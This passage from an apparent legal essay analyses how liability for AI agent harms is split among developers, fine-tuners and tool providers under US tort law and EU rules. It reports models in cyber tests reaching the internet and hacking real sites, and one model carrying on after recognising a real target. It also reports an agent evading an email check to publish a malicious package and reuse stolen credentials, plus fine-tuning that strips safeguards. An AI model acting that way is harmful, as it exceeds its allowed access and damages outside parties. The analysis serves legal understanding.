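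States disagree about whether a manufacturer is still liable when it could have predicted the change. Most courts hold that a foreseeable change doesn't necessarily protect the manufacturer. California's standard jury instruction applies a demanding version of this rule, requiring the manufacturer to prove that the change was so "highly extraordinary" that it was not reasonably foreseeable. The reasoning behind the rule is that a company expecting its customers to remove a guard can make the guard harder to remove, or design the machine to be safer without one.

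New York law favours manufacturers more. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer cut a hole in the safety gate supplied with a plastic-moulding machine so that it could mould beads onto a cord, and the machine caught a worker's hand. There was evidence that the manufacturer knew, or should have known, that the gate made this customer's work impossible. New York's highest court still ruled for the manufacturer, holding that a manufacturer isn't responsible when someone else destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification may have been".

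The same court limited the effect of this rule in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which concerned a meat grinder whose guard someone had removed after the sale. Hobart, the manufacturer, knew that a significant number of its customers had removed the guards. The court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn users about the danger of a later change, even where *Robinson* would defeat a design claim.

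A North Carolina statute protects a manufacturer if someone else's alteration of its product was a proximate cause of the injury, unless the alteration followed the manufacturer's instructions or had its express consent. A court applying this to an open-weight model would have to decide whether a licence that lets anyone modify the model counts as express consent to a particular modification. The developer would argue that it consented to modification in general and prohibited dangerous uses.

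These product liability rules matter most if a court treats the model as a product. In a negligence claim, the same facts bear on proximate cause. A foreseeable alteration usually doesn't break the causal connection between the developer's carelessness and the injury, so a plaintiff who can't use product liability will still be arguing about foreseeability.

Changing a product can make someone liable as its manufacturer. American courts have often treated companies that rebuild machinery as manufacturers, while repairers are usually liable only for careless work. A fine-tuner that turns a general model into a purchasing agent and sells it under its own name resembles a rebuilder. A consultant who fine-tunes a model that the client already has looks more like a repairer, and an injured person would probably have to prove that the consultant was careless.

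### Deliberate removal of safeguards

If the fine-tuner trained the purchasing agent to stop refusing instructions, because refusals annoyed its customers, it would be the easiest defendant to sue. It knew which protection it was removing and could foresee that an agent without it might do something illegal. The injured company could sue for negligence and, if the court regards the agent as a product, for defective design, since leaving the safeguards in place was an obvious alternative. In California, Section 1714.46 would stop the fine-tuner from arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

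If the fine-tuner is an anonymous person who uploaded the altered model for free, the injured company would find it harder to recover anything. Product liability probably wouldn't cover a free upload, so the company would likely have to sue for negligence, and the person may be impossible to identify or too poor to pay.

The claim against the original developer would then matter more, and its strength depends on the state. Under the *Robinson* rule, a design claim would probably fail because the fine-tuner destroyed a key safety feature. In California, the developer could hardly call the removal of safeguards extraordinary, since researchers have published work on it for years. But the plaintiff would still have to show what the developer should have done differently. Nobody has an established way to make safeguards permanent in a model that anyone can retrain, so the plaintiff may have to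 argue that the developer should have kept dangerous abilities out of the model or not published the weights. American courts are reluctant to hold that a whole category of product should never have been sold. A warning claim wouldn't help much, since the person who removed the safeguards already knew the danger.

The developer has a weaker defense if the fine-tuner used the developer's own service. The developer ran the training itself, so it can't argue that a stranger changed the product after it left its control. The dispute would be about whether the developer used reasonable care in screening the data and testing the result.

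### Accidental weakening through business data

Suppose the fine-tuner trained the agent on ordinary purchase orders and emails, and this unintentionally weakened its safeguards against breaking into computer systems. The stronger criticism of the fine-tuner is that it didn't check the safeguards afterwards, since using its own business data wasn't careless in itself. Repeating a set of refusal tests would cost little compared with a $40 million loss, although a small firm may not know which tests to run or how to test an agent properly. If similar firms don't retest either, the fine-tuner could cite this as evidence of normal practice, but a jury could conclude that the practice was careless.

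The parties would also argue about whether the fine-tuning made any difference. Hacker and Holweg recommend keeping a copy of the original model, so that investigators can test both versions on the same inputs. If the original behaves properly, they think it is reasonable to attribute the fault to the customisation. This is a sensible way to find out which version misbehaves, but it doesn't fully settle who was careless. A developer that encourages customers to fine-tune its model, and knows that harmless data can weaken the safeguards, has some responsibility to tell them so. Hacker and Holweg therefore make an exception where the developer failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations.

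The warning claim against the developer is much stronger here than in the case of deliberate removal. A firm that wanted a safe agent would probably have retested it if warned, as a grocer might have replaced the guard on the grinder. The developer would also struggle to claim that the change was unforeseeable, because it had invited customers to make this kind of change. In North Carolina, if the fine-tuner followed the developer's own tutorial, the plaintiff would have a good argument that the alteration followed the manufacturer's instructions.

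*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes tracing the decisions people made at each stage of building an AI system and grading each party's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the result was. On this approach, someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards would bear more responsibility than the firm that fine-tuned on purchase orders. The approach doesn't specify how much more a jury should assign, and Hilbert lists the question of who owes what share among the remaining gaps.

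### A flaw that was already there

In the third case, the original model already tended to break into systems when it couldn't finish a task by ordinary means. The fine-tuner taught it purchasing vocabulary but didn't change this tendency. Even New York's version of the defence would not protect the developer, because the fine-tuning didn't cause the injury. The injured company could sue the developer for testing the model badly or for releasing it despite the test results.

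The fine-tuner might still be liable. American product liability can reach a commercial seller that didn't create the defect. Many states protect sellers that merely pass a product along, but a company that rebuilt the model for a new purpose did more than that. Like Buick in *MacPherson*, it could be liable for a defect it should have found in a component from another company. In a negligence claim, the fine-tuner's best defence would be that it couldn't have found the problem with the tests available to a firm of its size. That defence would be weaker if it gave the agent access to payments without testing it first.

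Real cases may not fit into one category. Suppose experts run a model and its fine-tuned version 1,000 times each on the same difficult task, and the original breaks into a system 3 times and the fine-tuned version 12 times. Fine-tuning quadrupled the risk, but the original was already dangerous, so the injured company could plausibly blame both firms. Without the original, the experts couldn't tell whether the fine-tuner had created the problem or inherited it, so fine-tuners that want to defend themselves later should keep a copy.

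### Substantial modification in the European Union

The European Parliament and Council's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024) treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. It compensates only individuals, so the company that lost $40 million could not use it, but a consumer whose files the agent destroyed might be able to.

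Under the Directive, someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. A change is substantial if it meets the threshold in the relevant product safety rules. Where those rules set no threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment didn't foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

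Read literally, the first condition produces an awkward result for AI. If a developer's risk assessment predicts that people will strip out the safeguards, the removal is a foreseen change, so it isn't a substantial modification and the person who did it isn't a manufacturer on this ground. That person could still qualify as one by putting their own name on the model, or be liable under national fault rules. A court might also decide that predicting a danger in general terms isn't the same as foreseeing a particular change. Without that distinction, the developer with the most thorough risk assessment would keep the most responsibility.

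A product stays within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer carries out, authorises or consents to its modification, or can still supply updates. A developer that fine-tunes a model on its own service meets both conditions. It can't escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the original release if a substantial modification within its control caused the defect.

Open weights are harder to classify, for much the same reason as in North Carolina. Under the Directive's preamble, a manufacturer doesn't consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. If courts apply the same thinking to modifications, publishing the weights alone would not be consent. But an open licence expressly permits modification, which goes further than failing to prohibit it. Courts have yet to decide whether that permission counts as consent.

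A modifier also has a defence if the defect relates to a part of the product that the modification didn't affect. This is easy to apply to a machine with a new motor and an old brake, but the parts of a neural network are difficult to separate. A fine-tuner that trained an add-on module could argue that it didn't change the original parameters, but the agent's behaviour comes from both together. A court would probably learn more by comparing how the two versions behave than by asking which parameters changed. A hobbyist who shares a free, open-source fine-tune outside any commercial activity falls outside the Directive, while a company that builds it into a commercial product can be liable for its defects.

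### The one-third rule in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which public authorities enforce, requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them, among other duties. The Act doesn't specify when a fine-tuner becomes the provider of a new model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a modifier as a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

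Suppose the developer trained the purchasing agent's original model on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words), using 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations). The fine-tuner has 20,000 purchasing conversations of about 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, which makes 60 million tokens. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Since the parameters are the same in both runs, the fine-tuning uses about 60 million ÷ 15 trillion, or four millionths, of the original compute, which is about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

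A fine-tuner that can't find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model uses a fallback threshold. The threshold depends on whether the original model is classed as having "systemic risk". This class covers the most capable models and is presumed to include any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train.

| What the fine-tuner knows about the original model | Threshold for becoming a provider | How many times larger the fine-tuning would have to be |
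|---|---|---|
| It took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 83,000 |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | About 930 |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 93,000 |

The fine-tuner is far below the threshold in every row. Oddly, the first two rows show that the threshold for the same model is 90 times lower when the original compute is unknown.

Few companies will cross the line, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers that become providers as exceptional. Cursor seems to be one of the exceptions with Composer 2. About a quarter of the model's compute came from the Kimi base model and the rest from Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). Cursor therefore used about three times the original model's compute, or nine times the one-third line. A modifier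 that crosses the line must document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the data it used. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the modifier must assess and reduce that risk.

The Commission chose a relative threshold so that it would treat large and small models alike, and because compute is easy to measure. But compute is a poor guide to danger, since a fine-tuner could remove a model's safeguards with ten examples and almost no compute, while Cursor's much larger effort might have made its model safer. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites fine-tuning as one of several ways to reach frontier capabilities without crossing a compute threshold. The guidelines partly allow for this, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the model changed significantly. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*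 (2026) makes the more basic criticism that the Commission never clearly defines an AI model, which leaves it uncertain whether some modified models are regulated at all.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service, the Commission doesn't assume that the customer is the modifier. It suggests that this may depend on who controls the weights, which would usually be the developer.

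None of this determines who pays damages, because the guidelines aren't binding and the Commission wrote that they do not apply to other EU laws, "including on liability". Hacker and Holweg would prefer that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. Because a compute threshold alone would miss small but dangerous changes, they would also test whether the modification introduces or amplifies a risk. Companies would benefit from having one status instead of two, but they would lose some certainty. A firm can calculate its compute in advance but can only estimate the risk it has added.

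California's legislature drew a similar line in SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most expensive AI models. Someone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below either threshold, the result would have remained a derivative of the original, and the original developer's safety duties would have extended to it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could turn out to be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

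### Whether to regulate fine-tuners directly

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three approaches for governments in the EU and UK to take towards "downstream developers", meaning anyone who fine-tunes or otherwise modifies someone else's model.

Governments could regulate these developers directly. Regulators could then act against a firm that makes a model dangerous instead of waiting for the original developer to act, and well-meaning firms would know their obligations. Even a simple registration duty would help governments see who is modifying what. The main objection is that so many people modify models. Hugging Face reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them modified versions of others, and the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which allows modification, grew from over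 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, and many of them would lack the skills or access to find the risks they had created.

A second approach is to make the original developers responsible for reducing the risk of later changes. They could test how easily further training makes a model dangerous, leave a margin of safety, check who their customers are and restrict some kinds of fine-tuning. This would build on what several developers already do. But it could encourage them to ban useful modifications or watch their customers too closely, and many of the measures would be impractical for open-weight models. A developer could also avoid rules that apply only to it by setting up a subsidiary to do the prohibited fine-tuning.

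The third approach is to avoid new regulation, clarify how tort law applies and publish voluntary guidance. Tort law can deal with risks that nobody anticipated, and it costs firms nothing if they never hurt anyone. Williams and colleagues think fine-tuners might foresee some harms more easily than the original developer, since they know the field where the model will be used. But victims will struggle to get the information they need, and courts may develop the rules too slowly to influence behaviour.

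Williams and colleagues recommend voluntary guidance now, duties on original developers to plan for modifications, and monitoring to see whether direct regulation becomes necessary. They acknowledge that verifiable examples of harm from modified models are "surprisingly scarce", although they suspect this is partly because causation is hard to prove. If direct regulation comes, they would limit it to people who modify a model that is already regulated. Those people would have to register and show either that the risk remained acceptable or that new precautions had dealt with it. These duties would apply if they intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way, or if there were other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk.

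This test would catch a company that deliberately removed safeguards, at least if the company obeyed the law or regulators could find it. It works less well when a company weakens them by accident. A firm that trains an agent on purchase orders and never tests it won't know that it weakened the safeguards and may have no particular reason to suspect it, but a more careful firm that runs the tests and finds a problem would have to register. Negligence law handles this better, because a firm can be liable for harm from a problem it should have discovered. If voluntary government guidance advised fine-tuners to repeat the safety tests after every training run, a plaintiff could use it as evidence of what a reasonably careful firm would have done.

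## Tool providers: when the supplier of a part answers for the whole

A tool provider supplies the software through which a model acts but, unlike a fine-tuner, doesn't change the model. Its lawyers would therefore argue that it sold a sound part and that other companies decided what to build with it. Makers of furnaces, truck seats and factory presses have relied on this argument for decades, and American courts usually accept it. In the purchasing-agent example, the connector's maker would probably owe part of the $40 million only if the connector itself was defective or the maker had a large role in building the agent.

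### What agents use

| Tool | What an agent does with it | How it could contribute to harm |
|---|---|---|
| Connector | Reads and writes in another program, such as a mailbox or a customer database | An intruder steals the access credentials it holds |
| Browser | Opens websites, fills in forms and presses buttons | The agent follows instructions that an attacker hid in a page |
| Code environment | Writes and runs programs on a computer set apart for that | The agent gets out and reaches other systems |
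| Payment service | Spends money | Nothing stops a mistaken transfer |
| Identity service | Shows other systems that it may act for someone | An impostor uses the same identity |
| Add-on marketplace | Finds and installs tools from many makers | The agent installs a malicious tool |

A code environment, often called a sandbox, also protects other systems from the agent's mistakes. Koebler (2026) reported in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that Meta had to repair a hole in the environment behind Muse, its personal agent, just before the launch. The flaw could have let a Muse user reach sensitive internal Meta databases. Meta was responsible for both the agent and its environment, so it could hardly have blamed a supplier. When an outside firm provides the environment, a court has to separate the two companies' responsibility.

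### The component part doctrine

Under section 5 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1997), a company that sells or otherwise distributes a component can be liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. In the first, the component itself is defective and the defect causes the harm. In the second, the component is sound, but its supplier substantially participates in integrating it into the design of the finished product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. Otherwise, the supplier generally isn't liable for harm from the finished product.

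The Tennessee Supreme Court adopted Section 5 in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). Davis worked at a Sharp microwave oven factory in Memphis. Komatsu supplied the metal presses, and another company, Orii, drew the layout of the production line to Sharp's specifications. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. But the layout placed a robot inside the protected area of the last press, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off. In 1996 Davis reached in to remove a scrap of metal, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand.

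Davis settled with Orii and lost to Komatsu in a federal trial court, which found that the presses had not been unreasonably dangerous when they left Komatsu's factory. His own expert had criticised the production line, not the press by itself. The federal appeals court then asked Tennessee's highest court whether state law included a component part doctrine. The Tennessee judges cited about 30 decisions from around the country and found that every court to consider the question had adopted the doctrine. They did not decide whether Komatsu should have won.

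The plaintiff generally has the burden of proof. California lawyers call the doctrine a defence, but the plaintiff must prove one of its two exceptions, according to the notes to the state's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule* (2025). This can be hard. In a Texas case, a driver injured in a garbage truck rollover sued the truck's manufacturer, Crane, which tried to pass the cost to Bostrom, the maker of the driver's seat. The driver's expert repeatedly testified that the seat was not defective, and Crane had designed the truck and chosen the seat. The Texas Supreme Court ruled for Bostrom in 2004, according to *The Buck Stops Here*, an article in the Florida Bar Journal. A plaintiff who sues a tool provider will likewise need an expert who can testify that the tool itself was defective, and not just the agent that used it.

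Section 5 applies to products, and a connector that runs on its maker's servers may count as a service. The plaintiff would then have to sue for negligence. The reasoning behind the doctrine would still help the provider, because courts have long expressed it as a limit on the duty of care. The Tennessee court quoted a passage stating that the duty to avoid foreseeable injury does not extend to anticipating how sound components could become dangerous in a unit that someone else designs, assembles and sells.

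### Why courts protect the suppliers of sound parts

The main reason for limiting suppliers' liability is the cost of checking other companies' products. The commentary to Section 5 describes it as unjust and inefficient to make a supplier scrutinise a product it had no role in developing, since another company is already responsible for that product. In *Crossfield v. Quality Control Equipment* (1993), a federal appeals court said that suppliers would have to hire experts to examine other firms' machines. If 5,000 businesses used the same calendar connector in their agents, its maker would have to study 5,000 agents, most of which it has never seen, and might have to charge a lot for something it now gives away.

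The rule covers raw materials and bulk goods too. In a 1973 Tennessee case, a spectator was hurt when bleachers collapsed, and the court refused to hold the lumber supplier strictly liable. The supplier hadn't known that the buyer would use the lumber for bleachers, and it hadn't recommended the inferior grade. A supplier of contaminated material gets no such protection, because the material itself is defective. The closest software equivalent to lumber is probably a general code library used in thousands of unrelated programs. The California Supreme Court has not decided whether the doctrine is limited to interchangeable goods. If it is, the maker of a specialised connector couldn't rely on it in California.

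Suppliers have an even better argument when the buyer is an expert. In litigation over silicone breast implants, a federal court in Alabama ruled in 1997 that a silicone supplier had no duty to warn the implant makers or their patients. The implant makers had changed the material substantially and were far better placed to judge the implant's risks. In such cases, California courts consider together whether the component is inherently dangerous, whether the buyer alters it significantly, whether the supplier helped to design the final product, and whether the final manufacturer could have discovered and disclosed the hazard.

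For AI tools, these facts vary with the customer. A frontier developer that buys a connector can take it apart and test it, but a ten-person firm building a purchasing agent may not be able to, and it will typically use the connector unaltered. The silicone decision is therefore a good precedent for a tool provider with large technical customers and a weaker one for a provider that advertises to beginners.

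*The Buck Stops Here* argues that Florida's courts should adopt Section 5, and it considers two objections. One is that a victim may get nothing if the final manufacturer is bankrupt. The article responds that most product cases carry this risk and that the law shouldn't encourage plaintiffs to add a supplier merely because it has money. That is a fair answer for garbage trucks, whose makers are usually established companies, but a weaker one for AI agents, which a very small firm can assemble from other companies' parts.

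The other objection is that suppliers could avoid liability by not finding out what their customers do. The article points to an exception to Section 5 for superior knowledge. A supplier may be liable if it knows much more than its customer about the danger of a particular use, or if its customer is clearly ignorant of the danger.

### Helping to build the finished product

A supplier substantially participates in the integration if, for example, the manufacturer invites it to design a part specifically for the finished product, or to help change the product so that the part fits. Playing a substantial role in choosing the part also counts. Building a part to the buyer's specifications isn't enough, and neither is technical service or advice by itself.

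Knowing the buyer's plans doesn't by itself make a supplier liable for the finished system. In *Kellar v. Inductotherm* (1978), a furnace maker knew how its customer planned to install the furnace, and the installation left an open pit beside it. A worker fell in and won a jury verdict, but the judge overturned it because the customer had created the pit and the furnace heated and stored metal properly. In *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell* (1996), a company made a metal tank to order, with holes for safety devices that nobody installed. New Jersey's highest court held that the company had no duty to install them or to warn the people who used the finished system.

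A tool provider that publishes documentation and answers support questions is in roughly the same position as the furnace maker. Its position changes if its engineers go to the customer's office and decide which tools the agent will have and how it will use them. Many software companies offer this kind of help to their biggest customers, and the engineers' emails would be the plaintiff's best evidence. Google faced a claim as a component maker in *Garcia*, but the parties settled before any court decided how much participation makes a component maker liable.

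Suppliers have also lost cases in more specific circumstances. *The Buck Stops Here* cites a 2002 survey by David Fischer, who found four common ones: the supplier also designs the final product, the part has only one use, the part has several uses but is dangerous in most of them, or the supplier makes the part to a design it knows is unreasonably dangerous. The single-use category could matter a lot for software built only for AI agents.

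In California, the doctrine also doesn't apply when the supplied item itself causes the injury while the customer uses it as the supplier intended. If a browser tool deletes a customer's files every time someone follows the maker's instructions, the maker can't blame the way the customer integrated it.

### A connector with a security flaw

The case against a tool provider would be easiest if the connector in the purchasing agent accepted commands without checking who sent them, and a criminal used this to direct the agent into the injured company's systems. The connector would have been defective when it left the provider, a reasonable alternative design would have been available, and the injured company wouldn't have to prove that the provider helped build the agent. The provider could argue that the criminal caused the loss, but a court is unlikely to find the crime unforeseeable, because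 the purpose of checking who sends commands is to keep criminals out. The European Union's Product Liability Directive also makes manufacturers of defective components liable.

Some of the largest failures have involved the tool provider's own security rather than a flaw in the tool. Drift, an AI chat agent from the marketing software company Salesloft, connects to customers' other programs with OAuth tokens, which let one program into another without a password. Intruders got into Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole these tokens, according to the law firm McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The Google Threat Intelligence Group found that the intruders used them from 8 August to at least 18 August to export large volumes of data from companies' Salesforce accounts. The breach affected more than 700 organizations,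 according to BeyondMachines' *Massive data breach compromises over 700 organizations*.

A plaintiff in this situation would do better with negligence than with Section 5, because the connector may have worked as Salesloft designed it. The question in negligence is whether Salesloft took reasonable care of the keys. Caulder (2025) reported in *Salesloft, AppFolio Face Class Action Over Data Breach* that by mid-October 2025 Salesloft and AppFolio, another software company, faced a proposed class action in a Georgia federal court over the exposure of personal information.

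In a similar failure in March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, open-source software that links applications to AI models. Mercor, which recruits people to produce training data for AI developers, was one of the reportedly thousands of companies affected. The intruders reportedly took several terabytes of data from Mercor, potentially including sensitive information about job candidates and contractors, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, a law firm suing Mercor. Mercor soon faced at least four class actions, with claims including negligence, invasion of privacy and breach of an implied contract, as SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reported.

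One of the earliest suits, from 1 April, names only Mercor, according to ComplianceHub.Wiki. Another alleges that Mercor and two of its vendors, LiteLLM and Delve, were all negligent, Bloomberg Law reported. Some lawyers probably left the vendors out because the case for a duty is stronger against Mercor. Mercor collected the information and dealt directly with the people concerned, so its duty to protect the data is fairly plain. LiteLLM's makers had no dealings with those people and gave the software away. The plaintiffs who sued LiteLLM would need to persuade a court that a company distributing free software must take care to protect strangers whose data is on systems that use it. A court could reasonably agree, since a supplier of software that holds the keys to thousands of systems can foresee what thieves would do with them.

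Section 5 would help little with most of these losses anyway, because it covers harm to people and property, and the theft of personal information often causes neither.

### A sound connector with too many permissions

In the next version of the example, the connector has no defect, but the deployer gave it an administrator's access to the company's email. The agent found a supplier's password in an old message and used it to break in. This closely resembles the pit beside the furnace. The deployer created the danger by giving a working part more access than it needed, so the tool provider should normally win.

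According to BTW Media, the damage from the Drift theft varied with what each customer had stored, how it had configured its Salesforce account and what the app could reach. A business that let the app see only a contact list would have lost less than one whose support tickets contained customers' passwords. Because Salesloft lost the keys, these choices wouldn't excuse it, but they would affect how much of the damage each business could fairly blame on it.

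The tool provider's position is worse if the excessive permissions were its own idea. Many connectors request a set of permissions during installation, and a busy customer accepts them. If the connector offers only full access or none, the customer has little to decide, and the plaintiff can criticise the connector's design. The provider is also in a worse position if the connector works with narrow access but the provider tells customers to grant full access. The lumber supplier in Tennessee won partly because it hadn't recommended the wood that failed.

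Customers also switch protections off. A connector might require a person's approval before it sends a payment, and a deployer might disable that step because it defeats the purpose of having an agent. Sharp did much the same when it ran the press with the light curtain off. Komatsu was in a good position because it had supplied the protection and somebody else had designed a line that couldn't run with it. But if a tool provider learns that most of its customers disable the approval step, it might have to warn them of the danger, like the maker of the meat grinder in *Liriano*.

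### A tool built for agents without limits

Suppose a company sells a payment tool specifically for AI agents. The tool lets an agent send any amount to anyone immediately, and nobody can reverse the payment. A payment page for people has a crude protection, because the person paying may notice an extra zero in the amount. An agent might not notice, and it could repeat the mistake several hundred times before anyone checked.

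A plaintiff could argue that the tool itself is defectively designed because it lacks obvious safeguards, such as a spending cap, a delay on large transfers or a way to cancel. The usual reason for protecting suppliers, that they would otherwise have to investigate each customer, is also less persuasive here. The provider knows that software will operate the tool and has presumably studied how agents fail, so it can learn without such an investigation that an agent may pay the same invoice twice.

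The provider's best reply is that the integrator, the company that builds the tool into an agent, knows better how the tool will be used. A $50,000 transfer is routine for a car manufacturer but could ruin a café, so the provider has no sensible way to pick one cap for both. Some customers also bought the tool because they wanted payments to go through without interruption. Any engineer who reads the documentation can see that the tool has no payment limit, so a competent integrator can add its own.

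That reply would be strong against a claim that the provider had picked the wrong number. But the provider could require the customer to enter a cap before the tool will run, and include a delay that the customer can shorten. This would cost little and leave the decision to the company that understands the business. A court is therefore more likely to fault the provider of a tool for agents for leaving out adjustable limits than for setting them incorrectly. If the customer then entered an absurdly high cap, the provider would be in the same position as the furnace maker.

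A duty to warn would depend mainly on who knew what. *Shell Oil v. Harrison*, a 1982 Florida appeals court decision, suggests who should receive the warning. Shell sold a toxic chemical in bulk, with warnings on its containers, and another company reformulated it and sold it to the public in glass jugs. A jug broke in the plaintiffs' garage and exposed them to the vapour. The court held that Shell had no duty to warn the ultimate users when others had formulated, packaged and labelled the product. By analogy, a tool provider would warn the businesses that build agents, and those businesses would be responsible for protecting everyone else, including the company that lost $40 million, which couldn't have acted on a warning.

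A tool provider can easily learn things that no single customer knows. It might see in its records that agents across hundreds of customers respond to a payment error by paying again, while each customer has seen this once and put it down to bad luck. A supplier can lose its protection because of this kind of superior knowledge, which also fits the relative expertise factor in *AI Liability Along the Value Chain*. Courts worry about the burden on suppliers of writing a different warning for every use of a part, but that concern is much weaker here because the provider could send the same email to all its customers. The plaintiff would still have to show that the integrator would have read the email and acted on it.

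### The Irregular test environments

A clear recent example of a tool supplier at fault comes from AI safety testing. Irregular, a Tel Aviv start-up founded in 2023, builds simulated computer networks and measures how well unreleased models can hack them. Developers switch off the models' safeguards for these tests to measure raw capability, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), so containing the models depends more on how well the test environment is isolated.

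On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the internet during one of these tests and broken into an outside service. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", which had inadvertently given the model internet access (Griffin and Metz, *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*). Meta learned of the break-in from Irregular. Meta later said that the model had changed a website's database and that the company's security team had reviewed more than 10,000 records of the model's activity (EconoTimes, *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*, 2026). Models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also got into outside systems during Irregular's tests.

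Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes one of the tests, in which a model helped a malicious employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular's engineers had invented the company's name, which through "human oversight" matched a real website. Because the environment could reach the internet, a few models attacked the real site. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Bloomberg that nobody had configured the isolation controls for the tests and that the firm had fixed this the same day. Bloomberg reported that Lahav also cited time pressure, because Irregular typically has two or three days to run thousands of simulations.

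The component part doctrine would probably not protect Irregular from a claim by the owner of a hacked website, because an environment that should have been sealed and wasn't is itself defective. If a court regarded the testing as a service, the owner could sue for negligence and point to two easy precautions, checking the connection and looking up the name before each run. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Semafor that blocking internet access was a matter of "basic control measures".

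Irregular's best point is that realistic tests sometimes need the internet, because real attackers use it. This doesn't help much with tests whose customers expected no connection. Irregular also stresses that the incidents were rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But a firm that runs thousands of simulations for each customer will reach 23,500 fairly quickly, so even at that rate it should expect a break-in eventually.

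Meta would have trouble putting all the blame on Irregular, because it chose to test the model's hacking ability and supplied the model. Since Meta commissioned the test and knew what it would encourage the model to do, it would gain little by arguing that the model was only a component and that Irregular built the test around it. Two days after the disclosure, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent questions to Meta, not to Irregular. She asked what standards Meta sets for isolating such tests and whether its staff monitored them in real time, which a hacked company's lawyer would also want to know (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026).

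Anthropic's account of its own incidents is more useful to a plaintiff than Meta's short statement. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open internet connection to a "misunderstanding" between Anthropic and Irregular. Anthropic's instructions had told the model that it had no internet access, and neither firm knew this was wrong until Anthropic reviewed its records in July and found incidents dating back to April. Anthropic acknowledged that both sides could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, for example by checking every internet path beforehand and watching the logs during the tests. Irregular has promised a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with its customers. A judge could reasonably find both companies careless on these facts.

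Irregular could also point to how the models behaved. One older Claude model recognised that it had reached a real company and carried on, while a newer one stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Irregular could argue that a better-trained model would have done less damage through the same open connection, and that training was the developer's job. This wouldn't excuse the open connection, but it could reduce Irregular's share of the damages.

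OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was different because the agents escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown software flaw. A supplier whose sandbox fails this way can argue that reasonable testing would have missed the flaw, but a firm that left the internet connected can't make that argument.

None of the hacked organisations seems to have sued Irregular. In August, neither Irregular nor its customers had said whether any of the victims was considering it, according to The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. At least two of Anthropic's three victims hadn't noticed the intrusion until Anthropic told them, so they are unlikely to have large losses to claim.

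### A general service that an agent happens to use

Agents also use ordinary services whose owners never planned for them. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. It needed an email address to open an account. It couldn't get the phone number that one email provider required, so it found a free provider that didn't require one. The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.

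The security company would have a poor claim against PyPI or the email provider. Nobody had chosen either service as a part of the test, and both serve the general public. If a lumber yard doesn't have to ask what its customers are building, a free email service presumably doesn't have to ask whether each new customer is human. PyPI also responded fairly well, since its security systems removed the package automatically.

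The answer could change if the service learned of a specific problem and could easily stop it. Suppose the email provider received reports that one operator's agents were opening thousands of accounts for fraud, and it didn't close them. The claim would then rest on what the provider knew and could control, and whether an email account is a component wouldn't matter much.

A provider can also choose to turn a general service into a tool for agents. If the email provider advertised mailboxes for AI agents, with a way to open them automatically and a price per thousand, it could no longer claim that agents merely happened to use its service. It would have to consider limiting how many accounts one agent can open and how many messages each can send, just as the seller of the payment tool should have considered limits on transfers.

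## Cloud compute providers: when supplying a customer becomes helping its wrong

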